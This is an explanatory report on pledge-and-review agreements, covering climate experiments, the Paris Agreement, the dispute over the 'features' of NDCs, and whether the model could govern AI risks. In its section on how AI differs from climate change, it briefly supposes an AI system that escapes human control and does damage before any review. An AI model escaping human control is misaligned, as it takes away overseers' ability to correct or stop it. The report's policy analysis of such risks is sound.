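
The players first proposed a target for the group, and the median proposal became the target. They then announced nonbinding individual pledges and contributed chips in two stages. Everyone could see what everyone else had done. One version of the game had no review. In the other three, players graded each other from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), either after the pledges, between the two contribution stages, or at the end. They saw the average grades, which did not affect anyone's earnings.

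Review raised pledges in all three versions, although some of the differences were only weakly significant, and it raised targets significantly in two. It had much less effect on contributions. The largest difference was in the version with grades at the end, where contributions were 19 percent higher than without review and the average risk of catastrophe fell from 84 to 62 percent. That would be a worthwhile improvement if it were real, but the result has a P value of .112, meaning a difference at least this large would appear about 11 percent of the time even if review had no effect. Each version had only about ten groups, and their contributions varied widely, from 25 to 95 chips in the version with grades at the end. The differences in contributions in the other two versions with review were smaller and could also be chance.

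Players gave about 0.8 of a chip more for each additional chip they expected the others to contribute on average, but only 0.3 more for each additional chip they had pledged themselves. Review worked indirectly, by raising the targets. Higher targets led to higher pledges, which made players expect more of each other.

These expectations were often wrong. High pledges were necessary for high contributions but not sufficient. The six groups that contributed 50 chips or fewer had pledged 74.5 on average, enough to cut the risk to about half if they had kept their word. These groups had an average of 1.7 members who gave almost nothing in the first stage, and players who had been willing to cooperate then reduced their own contributions. The eleven most successful groups had only one such free rider in total.

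Before anyone had contributed, players gave better grades to those who had pledged more. At the end, other things being equal, they gave worse grades to those with high pledges, because many had not kept them. Players also graded themselves more generously than their peers graded them.

The experiment leaves out much of real climate politics. Students played for small sums in groups of five and had perfect information about each other, which governments lack. Barrett and Dannenberg thought the missing complications would not obviously favor cooperation. They found no sign that review did harm and recommended combining it with other measures rather than replacing it.

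### When the others can say no

Pledges may be more useful if other parties can reject them. *A theory of pledge-and-review bargaining* (Harstad, 2022) analyzes a negotiation in which each country proposes only its own contribution, and then every country must accept the whole package. If any country refuses, they all try again later.

Without uncertainty, this procedure achieves nothing. Suppose everyone expects a country to pledge a cut of 10, but it offers 9.9. The others would rather accept the lower offer than lose time over 0.1. A pledge of 10 is therefore not credible. The same reasoning applies to 9.9 and then 9.8, until each country pledges only what it would have done anyway.

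The result changes if countries cannot predict how patient the others will be. A slightly smaller pledge then carries some risk that another government will reject the package, and countries offer more to reduce that risk. Harstad gives an example with two countries, in which country 1 benefits from country 2's cut, *x*₂, and pays an increasing cost for its own cut, *x*₁:

*U*₁ = *x*₂ − *x*₁²/2

Country 2's payoff has the same form. Acting alone, each country would cut nothing. The best outcome for both is for each to cut 1, for a payoff of 0.5 each. In Harstad's solution, each country chooses its pledge as if it gave some weight, *w*, to the other's payoff. Country 1 maximizes *U*₁ × *U*₂ʷ, which requires *x*₁/*U*₁ = *w*/*U*₂. Identical countries have equal payoffs, so each pledges *x* = *w*.

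If *w* is 0.5, each country makes half of the ideal cut and gets a payoff of 0.375, or three-quarters of the best possible gain. The weight *w* is zero when there is no uncertainty and rises as the other side becomes harder to predict. It is lower when the same events make all governments patient, because they then lose little from a rejection.

Harstad's model fits the period before the Paris conference better than the period since. Governments adopt climate treaties by consensus, and a few countries, including Bolivia, Sudan and Venezuela, had blocked the adoption of the Copenhagen accord in 2009. In 2015, a government that offered too little could reasonably fear that the talks would fail again. Now the Agreement is in force, and no other country has to approve a new NDC. The model therefore explains why the first pledges might have exceeded business as usual, but not why later ones should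 go further.

Lippert and Tremewan (2021), in *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory*, tested a simplified version of the model at the University of Auckland. Pairs of players each had 12 units, and every unit contributed paid 0.75 to both. In the ordinary game, players simply contributed, while in the versions with review they made pledges that took effect only if both players approved. If either refused, each received a fallback payment. They played 20 rounds, changing partners each time.

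Payoffs were about 10 percent higher with review. The average contribution was 2.6 units in the ordinary game and 5.5 with review and a fixed fallback payment. Contributions declined over the rounds in the ordinary game, as they usually do in such experiments, but they did not in the version with the fixed payment.

Uncertainty, however, had the opposite effect to the one Harstad's theory predicts. When players did not know their fallback payments until after they had pledged, average contributions should have been at least 9 units but were only 3.3. Lippert and Tremewan suggest that players used the uncertainty as an excuse for low pledges and accepted the same excuse from their partners. More of them voted for deals that cost them money and helped the other player.

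The two experiments probably reached different results on review because "review" means different things in them. In Auckland, a player could offer a lot without risk. If the partner offered too little, the player could reject the deal and keep the fallback payment, and if both accepted, neither could break their promise. In Magdeburg, a player who contributed generously could lose the money to free riders and could respond only by giving them a bad grade. Paris is much closer to the Magdeburg game. Its pledges take effect without anyone's approval, governments can break them, and a government that dislikes another's pledge still has to live with the resulting climate change.

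### Penalties for missing a voluntary pledge

*Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim, 2025) reports an experiment on whether penalties solve the problem of broken promises. The 371 participants, in Singapore, played online in groups of three. Players chose how much to produce and earned more the more they produced, but total production raised each player's risk of a disaster that would wipe out that round's earnings. The group would do best if each player produced 19.2 units, while self-interested players would in theory produce 25.8 each.

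After three ordinary rounds, members of some groups could make pledges, accept or reject them by majority vote, and then decide individually whether to join the agreement. In some of these groups, members who produced more than they had pledged lost 8 points for each extra unit, which earned them 12 points. Some groups also had peer evaluation, in which players moved reputation points from one member to another. The player with the most points at the end had a tree planted in their name.

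| Version of the game | Average production | Joined the agreement | Pledged less than their earlier production | Kept the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pledges | 23.5 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Peer evaluation only | 23.2 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Pledges | 23.6 | 85% | 33% | 90% |
| Pledges and peer evaluation | 23.5 | 89% | 16% | 94% |
| Pledges and penalties | 24.0 | 80% | 19% | 98% |
| Pledges, penalties and peer evaluation | 23.6 | 67% | 13% | 96% |

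The last two columns cover only players who joined. Almost all of them kept their pledges, and production was the same as without any agreement, because most had promised no more than they were already doing. Penalties made players slightly more likely to keep their pledges but had no effect on production. A player could avoid the penalty by making an easy pledge or by staying out.

Peer evaluation may even have weakened pledges. When Del Ponte and colleagues added it to the game without penalties, the share of ambitious pledges fell from 33 to 16 percent, although the difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Players who lost reputation points did not produce less afterwards.

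Easy targets explain the high compliance here, as they do for many of the G20 members that are on track. Adding penalties to such a system without controlling the content of the pledges may improve compliance without changing behavior.

### How review has worked in other treaties

Governments have reviewed each other for decades in other fields, and their experience is more realistic but less controlled evidence than student games. Raiser and colleagues searched for research on five global review systems and narrowed 3,552 papers to 78. Two cover human rights: the Universal Periodic Review, in which governments question each other at the UN Human Rights Council, and the expert committees that monitor UN human rights treaties. The others are the World Trade Organization's (WTO) reviews of trade policy, the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) regular consultations with its members, and the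 International Labour Organization's (ILO) supervision of labor standards.

They found six factors that influenced how well all five systems worked:

| Factor | Experience elsewhere | The Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate information | IMF staff visit countries and gather their own data; most other systems rely mainly on what states report | Detailed reports by states, but some countries lack the capacity to produce them |
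| Expert or peer review | Experts help states learn; peers apply more political pressure | Has both, but the "facilitative" approach may keep them from being critical |
| Repetition | Effects build up over time, especially if reviewers follow up earlier recommendations | Regular reviews, but decades of annual UN climate talks have produced too little action |
| Capacity to review | Every system except the IMF's is short of resources | Uncertain whether the secretariat can handle the workload |
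| Transparency | Published results help campaigners press their own governments | Publishes its results, but outside groups may only observe the peer review |
| Practical recommendations | Often too vague to act on | Reviewers may not assess whether a pledge is adequate |

Paris does fairly well at designing its reporting, combining expert and peer review, and repeating the process. Raiser and colleagues identified two major deficiencies: nothing checks whether pledges and policies are adequate, and such a large review may lack the resources it needs. They suggested that campaign groups and other outsiders could partly make up for both. Human rights committees, for example, use "shadow reports" from such groups to supplement what governments tell them.

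Review alone rarely changed policy much, and political context mattered more. The IMF has influence partly because its staff are a respected source of economic analysis, so a climate secretariat would not gain that influence by copying the IMF's procedures.

Raiser and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the comparison. They did not weight the papers by quality, and the five systems differ in so many ways that it is hard to show which feature caused which result. None of the five systems has anything like the ratchet either, so the evidence is about whether review makes states comply with existing commitments, and only indirectly about whether it makes them promise more.

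### How much credit the Agreement deserves

The Paris Agreement very probably led many governments, especially in developing countries without Kyoto targets, to set targets and make plans that they would otherwise have made later or not at all. The experiments and the OECD survey agree best on this point, since both found a stronger effect on targets than on what people then did.

The Agreement plausibly reduced emissions, but this is much less certain. National policies have reduced emissions, and Paris presumably encouraged some of them. Emissions are most likely somewhat lower than they would have been without the Agreement, but nobody can yet estimate the difference with any precision, and the evidence does not rule out an effect close to zero. The much larger claim that the Agreement brought projected warming down from nearly 4 °C to below 3 °C is hard to defend, because cheaper technology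 and corrected forecasts account for some of that fall.

The US withdrawal will not settle whether the Agreement caused the improvement, even though it gives researchers a large country outside the Agreement to study. The government that left also rolled back climate policy at home, so a rise in US emissions could come from either decision, or from the politics behind both. *Did the Paris Climate Agreement Work?*, an account of the research by Jiang and colleagues, puts the warming from the withdrawal at 0.1 °C, by comparing current US trends with a future in which the country met its pledge and kept improving at the same rate. But the United States was already set to miss its first pledge, a cut of 26 to 28 percent from 2005 levels by 2025, according to E&E News. Some of that warming would probably have happened even if the country had stayed.

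## Whether AI risks suit a pledge-and-review agreement

Pledge and review works best on problems where each party wants to cooperate as long as it can trust the others to do the same. Sharing reports of AI accidents is probably such a problem, but a race to build the most capable models probably isn't, because a party that breaks its promise could gain a great deal before anyone notices. Anyone designing an AI agreement should therefore decide which problem it has to solve before copying the Paris model.

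### The case for an AI Paris Agreement

Supporters argue first that such an agreement is politically possible. Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister, argues in *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* (2026), published by Pearls and Irritations, that the United States and China each believe falling behind would leave them vulnerable. Neither is likely to accept limits the other helped write, but both might accept a system in which each chooses its own commitments. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* (2025) suggests that this freedom brought more countries into the Paris Agreement, while Kyoto's negotiated targets probably kept some large polluters out.

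Pledges can also start before experts agree on how serious the danger is, and become stricter as the experts learn more. In *After Paris* (2025), the policy analyst Jared Perlo points out that governments held their first annual climate conference in 1995, years before there was a strong scientific consensus. Perlo wants binding AI rules, but the point also supports starting with pledges.

The proposals differ in what they would take from Paris:

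- Palacio would keep its "voluntary commitments, mutual pressure, regular updates, reliable measurement and broad participation". To these she would add elements of nuclear arms control, including mandatory incident reporting, independent testing of dangerous systems, and political bodies that can impose consequences on parties that ignore their commitments.
- *Towards a Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons from the Paris Agreement* would keep the mix of national autonomy and shared goals, as well as different treatment for countries at different stages of development. It proposes to introduce the agreement in phases, with technical help for poorer countries and separate arrangements for different areas of AI.
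- Harvard International Review mainly values the signal that a broad agreement would send about diplomacy between rivals. It notes that most experts who compare the two fields recommend a scientific body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, not a treaty.

Palacio's version would be stronger than the Paris Agreement but would lose much of what made that agreement easy to join. A government that refuses a binding treaty would probably object to its mandatory reporting and outside testers for the same reasons. Nearly every country signed the Paris Agreement, but that does not mean as many would sign this one. The proposal to treat different areas of AI separately is more promising, since they may need different kinds of agreement.

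### How AI differs from climate change

| | Climate change | AI | Effect on pledge and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of measurement | Tonnes of greenhouse gas | None in common use | Harder |
| Who has to act | Nearly 200 states | A few companies in a few states | Easier to negotiate, but more fragile |
| How harm arises | Builds up over decades | Could be sudden | Harder |
| What outsiders can observe | Enough to estimate emissions | Data centers, but not training or internal use | Harder |
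| Cost of acting responsibly | Fell as clean technology became cheaper | Safety work may slow a competitor | Harder, with exceptions |

Analysts can calculate an emissions gap because every climate pledge can be converted into tonnes. The closest equivalent for AI is training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, explains that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and that chips are easier to detect and count than software. But better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so any fixed compute threshold goes out of date. The proposals reviewed would regulate models above thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference.

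Safety tests do not provide a common unit either. Small changes in a test's wording can considerably change a model's score. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, said in 2024 that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe.

**The number of parties.** Perlo notes that a few nations, mainly the United States and China, control frontier AI, and thinks India, Russia and Brazil are unlikely ever to matter as much in AI as they do in emissions. An agreement could therefore be useful with very few members. It would not need the support of 193 states, which a speaker at a UN meeting on AI in Geneva in 2026 called "almost impossible" to get, according to Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI*.

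Having so few parties also weakens the argument for copying Paris, whose main achievement was to include almost everyone. If two governments and a handful of companies are enough, they could negotiate specific terms instead. A small agreement is also more fragile. Europe's emission cuts are still worth having now that the United States has left the Paris Agreement, but one leading AI state's restraint might achieve little if the other withdrew. The group may not stay small either, since models are getting cheaper and, as Palacio points out, capabilities spread easily once they exist as software.

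When a country misses a climate pledge, warming gets somewhat worse, but there is still time to do better in the next round. An AI system that helped someone build a biological weapon, or that escaped human control, could do most of its damage before the next review.

Safety efforts also don't add up the way emission cuts do. A country that cuts twice as much as it promised makes up for another country's failure, but extra caution at one AI company does not make a competitor's model safer. Protection against a catastrophe therefore depends heavily on the least careful developer, whom a review of collective progress like the global stocktake could easily miss. Other AI harms, such as fraud, build up more gradually, which gives repeated reviews time to work.

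**What outsiders can see.** Researchers can estimate a country's emissions from the fuel it burns, even if its government reports nothing. For AI, Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial records the most feasible way to look for computing hardware, followed by remote sensing (such as satellite images of data centers), inspections, and monitoring devices inside the chips. The easiest methods can show roughly where the chips are, but they reveal much less about which model a company is training or what its staff do with a model before release.

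**Competitive pressure.** A government can now meet part of its climate pledge by buying the cheapest electricity. AI companies also have selfish reasons to do some safety work, since customers want reliable products and no developer wants a competitor to steal its model. But a company that delays a release for several months to test for dangerous abilities gives its competitors time to catch up. Countries also worry about losing ground to rivals. According to Harvard International Review, many Americans believe that more AI governance could give Chinese firms a "leg up".

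### When a promise is enough

A simple game shows why it matters so much what developers give up by holding back. Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to hold back a risky model until it passes safety tests or to race ahead with it. The invented numbers below give the value of each outcome, first for A and then for B. The two versions of the game differ only in how much a developer gains by racing while the other holds back.

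| What they do | Small gain from racing alone | Large gain from racing alone |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| A holds back, B races | 0, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races, B holds back | 3, 0 | 5, 0 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

With the small gain, A does best by copying B, whether B races or holds back. If B holds back, A gets 4 by doing the same and only 3 by racing. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each player will cooperate if it is sure enough that the other will. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B holding back. Holding back is then worth 4*p* to A on average, while racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. A should hold back if *p* is above two-thirds, so it would race at 50 percent and hold back at 80 percent.

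A non-binding agreement can help by raising A's confidence that B will hold back from 50 to 80 percent. But a promise alone may not be enough, because B has a reason to promise restraint whatever it intends to do. Even if B plans to race, it gets 3 if A holds back and only 2 if A races. A therefore needs some evidence about B's conduct, which the review is meant to provide.

With the large gain, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. By racing, A gets 5 instead of 4 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if B races. Racing is better in both cases, so A will race even if it is certain that B will hold back. Both end up with 2, although each would get 4 if both held back.

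To change this result, an agreement has to change the payoffs. Suppose a developer caught racing while the other holds back loses 3, perhaps through trade restrictions, and the chance of getting caught is *q*. Racing alone is then worth 5 − 3*q* on average. This is less than 4 if *q* is above one-third, which turns the game back into an assurance game. The payoffs change only if there is both a penalty and some chance of detection.

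Which version describes AI depends largely on what leaders believe. They have less to gain from racing alone if they think a dangerous model would also harm the country that built it, and more if they think the first country to build a much more capable model will have a lasting military advantage. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent sounded closer to the second view in November 2026, when he said US labs needed to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to the Reuters story *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

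### Stronger agreements and their costs

Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty that regulates all models above a compute threshold, ideally including military ones. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, would set and revise the threshold. Developers of models above it would have to accept audits of their models, security and risk management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, member states would have to make sure development paused. The treaty would be effective only if both the United States and China joined.

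This design deals directly with the race, but governments would have to let testers stop a leading company on the basis of evaluations that are still immature. The institutes would probably also have to accept each other's results, because a country may not let foreign testers examine its most sensitive models. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that such a treaty may require politicians and the public to see the risk differently, and that people may respond only after AI has caused concrete harm.

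A *framework convention* is easier to start because governments first agree on broad duties and add the details later in protocols, as they did with the UN climate convention and the Kyoto Protocol. The legal scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, whose work Scholefield and colleagues summarize, recommend listing the planned AI protocols at the outset, with timelines for negotiating them. Without this list, the convention may stay vague.

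The main drawback is the time it takes to reach an agreement. Perlo points out that it took 21 annual conferences to produce the Paris Agreement. Governments may also leave out the most important activities to get a deal. The Council of Europe adopted the first legally binding AI treaty, a framework convention, in 2024, but critics object to its exceptions for private and military activities, according to Harvard International Review. The exception for private activities matters a great deal because private companies build most frontier models.

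Verification in the style of arms control would make cheating riskier. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can carry out a "challenge inspection" when one member suspects another of breaking the rules. Inspectors could visit data centers in the same way, supported by an international chip registry and chip features that detect unauthorized clusters. Scholefield and colleagues warn that the hardware methods need more research and that countries might have to replace or refit chips already in use. Inspectors would also come close to commercial and military secrets, which is one reason to expect resistance.

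Trade restrictions could provide the penalty. Under a proposal by Robert Trager and others, an international organization would certify states that met its standards, and certified states would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. Scholefield and colleagues cite research showing that treaties have worked better when they dealt with trade or finance and included enforcement. But losing access to the certified states' markets would be a weak threat if those markets were small, so this proposal also depends on the largest AI powers joining.

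### A first stage or a substitute

Supporters can reply that pledges are only a beginning. Some researchers whose work Scholefield and colleagues review expect non-binding agreements and shared norms to come first and prepare the way for stronger ones. Early agreements can also produce evidence, and Scholefield and colleagues want companies to report incidents partly because a record of harm could build support for stricter rules.

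The climate talks suggest that a voluntary agreement can't be counted on to become binding by itself. They moved from a broad convention to binding targets in Kyoto, and then to voluntary pledges in Paris. This doesn't prove that pledges displaced something stronger, since Kyoto was already in trouble.

Opponents worry that pledges will displace stronger rules. A company that has made a pledge can tell legislators that a law is no longer needed, and a government can tell its voters the same. At the G7 summit in 2026, AI executives offered to share some oversight with governments through common standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends that governments accept, provided that the standards are enforceable and that governments and civil society help write them. If governments accepted without those conditions, companies would have a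 large say in the rules used to judge their own conduct.

It will be hard to tell whether an offer like this prevents legislation, because nobody can observe the law that a parliament would otherwise have passed. Designers can still reduce the risk by stating that a pledge does not replace national law and by setting a date or a triggering event for negotiations on binding limits. Perlo suggests drafting binding agreements in advance, so that governments can act quickly if severe risks become concrete.

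### Where the United States and China stand

In 2026 the presidents of the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, began to discuss AI risks, but the two countries published very little that anyone could review. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Their earlier talks about AI guardrails ended with nothing signed, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

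The Washington summit had more concrete results. The two countries set up a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue's purpose was "to exchange views on risks and benefits" (Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. That same week, Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) noted that Trump was still rejecting guardrails in public.

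After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Xi and Trump had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports Xi's call for the two countries to guard against security risks and keep AI under human control, but does not mention guardrails.

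The day after the meeting, Bessent announced an agreement on military AI, but Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention one. According to Reuters, Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would require a human decision before an AI-controlled drone attacked a single vehicle. The second might not, if the attack was small or a commander had already approved the wider operation. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the agreement would work. Without more precise wording, a reviewer could not say whether either country had broken it.

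In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) conclude that neither country is ready to slow down but that they still have plenty to talk about. The summits fit this description, since their most specific result concerns communication about incidents and neither government has announced a limit on its own development of frontier AI.

Other countries have a separate forum. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the UN held its first global dialogue on AI in July 2026, with all 193 member states, and will hold the next session in New York in May 2027. This forum could host a pledge system with wide membership, but it could not make up for the absence of either leading power.

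### Which AI problems suit the model

| Problem | Suitability | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident reports | Good | Parties learn from each other and can exclude those that never share |
| Improving evaluation practice | Good | Better tests help everyone, and parties can revise them as they learn |
| Protecting models from theft | Moderate | Developers want this anyway, but outsiders cannot easily check it |
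| Human control of military AI | Poor without a clear text and some verification | The systems are secret and the advantage from cheating may be large |
| Limits on training or releasing frontier models | Poor | One party may gain a lot by racing while others hold back |

Parties that share incident reports can withhold them from a member that never provides any. This is a modest penalty that climate policy lacks, and it requires no court or trade sanctions. Parties may still hide their most embarrassing incidents, so the agreement would need to define which incidents they must report.

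Cooperation on evaluation has already begun. The UK and US institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in 2024. China had no official institute in early 2025, but Scholefield and colleagues cite research identifying five Chinese institutions that together did similar work. Countries could pledge to publish their test methods or try each other's tests on their own models, without handing over the models. Such pledges would not slow anyone down much, which makes them easier to keep but limits how much they can reduce the risk from a race.

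An unverified pledge to limit the race itself could do harm. In the game above, a developer does worst when it holds back while the other races. If an agreement made one side more trusting but the other no more likely to keep its word, that result would become more likely, and the deceived side would be harder to persuade the next time.

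## Writing pledges that can be compared

Pledge and review best suits AI problems such as sharing incident reports and improving evaluations, but these pledges only build trust if others can tell what each party has promised. The Paris Agreement shows the risk, because it lets Parties choose the form of their pledges as well as the size. Some NDCs can be converted into tonnes with simple arithmetic, while others depend on how fast an economy grows or on money that may never arrive. Governments have discussed more uniform pledges since 2015, most recently in November 2026, and still disagree. AI pledges are newer and fewer, so the parties making them can agree on the form first.

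### How climate pledges differ in kind

| Form of pledge | Example | What an outsider needs to convert it into tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute cut | United Kingdom: 81% below 1990 by 2035 | Emissions in the base year |
| Absolute cut from a peak | China: 7–10% below its peak by 2035 | The height of the peak |
| Cut per unit of GDP | China's earlier pledge: over 65% below 2005 by 2030 | Base-year emissions and GDP, and future GDP |
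| Cut below a projected baseline | Liberia: 64% below business as usual by 2035 | The projection |
| Policy without an emissions figure | Liberia: 200,000 more hectares of protected areas | An estimate of what the policy will achieve |

The two Liberian examples come from the same NDC, described in the UN Development Programme's *NDC Insights* series (2025). Many countries combine several forms in this way.

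Absolute cuts are the easiest pledges to work with, but even they are hard to rank. Nobody can tell from the percentages alone whether Japan's pledge to cut emissions by 60 percent from 2013 levels is more or less than the UK's 81 percent from 1990. China's pledge for 2035 has a different weakness, because the higher China's emissions climb before they peak, the more the pledge allows it to emit afterwards.

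A projected baseline gives a government even more room. Suppose a country emits 10 units today, projects 20 units for 2035 and pledges to stay 40 percent below that. It may then emit 12 units, which is 20 percent more than it emits now. If a more realistic projection would have been 13 units, the pledge requires a cut of only 8 percent from what would have happened anyway. To account for weak targets, Climate Action Tracker uses its projection of emissions under current policies whenever a target would allow more than that.

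Any of these pledges can also be conditional on outside support, and the conditions make a large difference to the total. The UN climate secretariat estimated that global emissions in 2030 would be 5.9 percent below the 2019 level if countries carried out their NDCs in full, but 0.8 percent above it without the conditional parts. The United States quoted these estimates in its submission to the climate talks, included in UNFCCC's *Compilation of in-session submissions* (2024).

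### The same pledge at three growth rates

A pledge to cut emissions per unit of GDP, often called an intensity target, shows how much can depend on a number that the pledge doesn't mention. Suppose that a country emits 10 Gt a year and promises to cut its emissions per unit of GDP by 40 percent in ten years. If its economy grows at a rate *g* each year, the pledge allows it to emit this much in the tenth year:

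10 × 0.6 × (1 + *g*)¹⁰

| Annual growth | Size of the economy after ten years (start = 100) | Emissions allowed | Change from today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 134 | 8.1 Gt | −19% |
| 5% | 163 | 9.8 Gt | −2% |
| 6% | 179 | 10.7 Gt | +7% |

The government meets its pledge in all three cases. If the growth rate is above about 5.2 percent, it can do so while its emissions rise. The first and last rows differ by 2.7 Gt, nearly half of the 6 Gt gap that UNEP calculates between the world's pledges for 2035 and a 2 °C scenario.

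Fast-growing countries have a fair reason to prefer this form, because they cannot predict their growth well and an absolute limit might force them to choose between their pledge and their development. An intensity target also still requires cuts in a slump. With no growth, the same pledge would require a cut to 6 Gt, whereas Russia met its absolute Kyoto target because its industry had collapsed. But nobody can add an intensity pledge to other countries' pledges without guessing a growth rate. The country could fix this by publishing the growth rate it expects and the resulting emissions in tonnes, or by adding a ceiling, such as 9 Gt, that applies however fast the economy grows.

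### The information that Parties must attach

In 2018 governments agreed on what a Party has to explain about its pledge. The rules are in decision 4/CMA.1, or UNFCCC's *Further guidance in relation to the mitigation section of decision 1/CP.21* (2018). They are mandatory from a Party's second NDC onwards and cover seven subjects:

- the reference point, such as a base year, with its value, the numerical target, the data sources and the circumstances in which the Party may update the values
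- the time frame, and whether the target applies to a single year or several
- the sectors and gases covered
- the planning process, including how the global stocktake informed the pledge
- assumptions and methods, including how the Party constructed any baseline
- why the Party considers its pledge fair and ambitious
- how the pledge contributes to the Agreement's goals

This is much more detailed than the guidance that accompanied the Agreement in 2015, according to the World Resources Institute's *Technical Details*. Under the accounting rules in a second annex, parties should use consistent methods, explain why they leave out any category of emissions, and try to keep counting any category they have included. The last rule makes it harder to meet a target by dropping a difficult sector partway through.

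In the previous round of pledges, 95 percent of Parties provided the information the guidance asked for, and 94 percent put a number on their targets, according to the UNFCCC (2024) synthesis of the NDCs. But the targets did not all cover the same gases. According to the US submission, every NDC covered CO2 and 91 percent covered methane, but only 54 percent covered hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases used mainly for cooling.

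The decision sets rules for how a Party explains its pledge, but almost none for the pledge itself. Parties must provide each item of information only "as applicable" to their NDC, so a government that sets no numerical target has no number to explain. In 2024 Switzerland reviewed the existing rules and found no binding requirement to submit a quantified target and no guidance on expressing targets in tonnes of CO2 equivalent, the unit that puts all greenhouse gases on one scale. Parties also do not have to say when their emissions will peak or how much they would do without outside support, and each Party judges for itself whether its pledge is fair.

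### The dispute over "features"

Negotiators discuss these missing rules under the heading "features". The term has no agreed definition, but the climate think tank C2ES (2024) notes that most people understand it to mean the characteristics of an NDC. Governments asked for guidance on features when they adopted the Paris Agreement. Negotiators had produced none by 2018, so governments postponed the subject until 2024. In Baku that year, they postponed it again, until the COP31 conference in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026.

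Chatterjee (2026) describes heated exchanges in Antalya in *Parties clash over 'features' of nationally determined contributions*, a report for Third World Network, an advocacy group sympathetic to developing countries. The EU, the UK, Switzerland, Norway, Canada and New Zealand wanted future NDCs to be quantifiable and comparable, with the same rule for rich and poor countries. So did the small island states and the least developed countries. They argued that with the world passing 1.5 °C of warming, governments need to assess how much every country is cutting emissions.

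The supporters had set out their case at greater length in Baku. The EU said that guidance could raise ambition, give investors a clearer signal and connect the global goal with national action. It insisted that countries would still determine their own pledges. The UK wanted targets in CO2 equivalent so that analysts could compare them and add them up. Switzerland argued that "pure national determination does not deliver a coherent international regime". It also saw new rules as a way to lock in the improvement, since most countries already followed the practices it proposed. Norway saw no need for further guidance in 2024 but supported it two years later.

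In Antalya, China spoke for the Like-Minded Developing Countries, a negotiating bloc, and said that NDCs do not exist to be added together and that comparing them would be "intrusive". It said the discussion should not become about "teaching Parties how to formulate their NDCs". India, the African Group and the Arab Group also defended national discretion, and Egypt called the preparation of an NDC a matter of national sovereignty. All of them objected to treating NDCs only as plans for cutting emissions, since the Agreement also deals with adaptation, finance and technology.

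Much of this stems from an argument about equity. A common standard for emission cuts doesn't account for who caused the warming or who can afford to act. Egypt pointed out that nobody has defined a pledge "aligned" with 1.5 °C, and that governments could do so only after working out each country's fair share, based on its historical responsibility. China noted that rich countries had not achieved the cuts of 25 to 40 percent by 2020 that climate scientists had indicated for them. The African Group said that those countries should lead, and should pay for more ambitious action elsewhere.

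The opponents accepted some comparison, but each side most wanted numbers for what the other owed. In its 2024 submission, the bloc for which China spoke wanted developed countries' emission targets to be "quantified and comparable, without conditions", while developing countries that lacked capacity or support could submit plans without numbers. The African Group said that any new features would also have to cover finance, with rich countries stating in their NDCs how much they would provide.

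Equity is a good reason not to rank countries by a single percentage, but a weaker reason to leave the allowed emissions, in tonnes, out of a pledge, because a country can publish that figure and argue in the same document that it is a fair share. If a country refuses to supply the figure, groups such as Climate Action Tracker still compare its pledge with others, but they have to choose the growth rates and baselines themselves.

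Chile raised a more difficult objection in Baku. It shared the concern about inadequate pledges but thought new features would not help, because ambition depends on what governments decide to do. Egypt similarly argued in Antalya that Parties could adopt the most complicated features and "still have no ambition". Comparable pledges would make weak ones easier to spot, but those pledges would improve only if governments then came under pressure to strengthen them.

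The officials chairing the talks proposed to continue in 2027. Several developing countries refused because they wanted to close the subject for good, while developed countries wanted to return to it in June. The Parties reached no consensus, according to Chatterjee and Kung's *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026). An unfinished item automatically goes on the next session's agenda under the UN climate talks' draft rules of procedure. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the conference also failed to adopt its main political text.

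### Why the form has to come first

Governments asked for guidance on the features of pledges eleven years ago and still have none. By the time they returned to the subject, each had written its pledges in the form that suited it, and a common form would have made some of those pledges look worse. Decisions require consensus, so the countries with the most to lose could block a common form.

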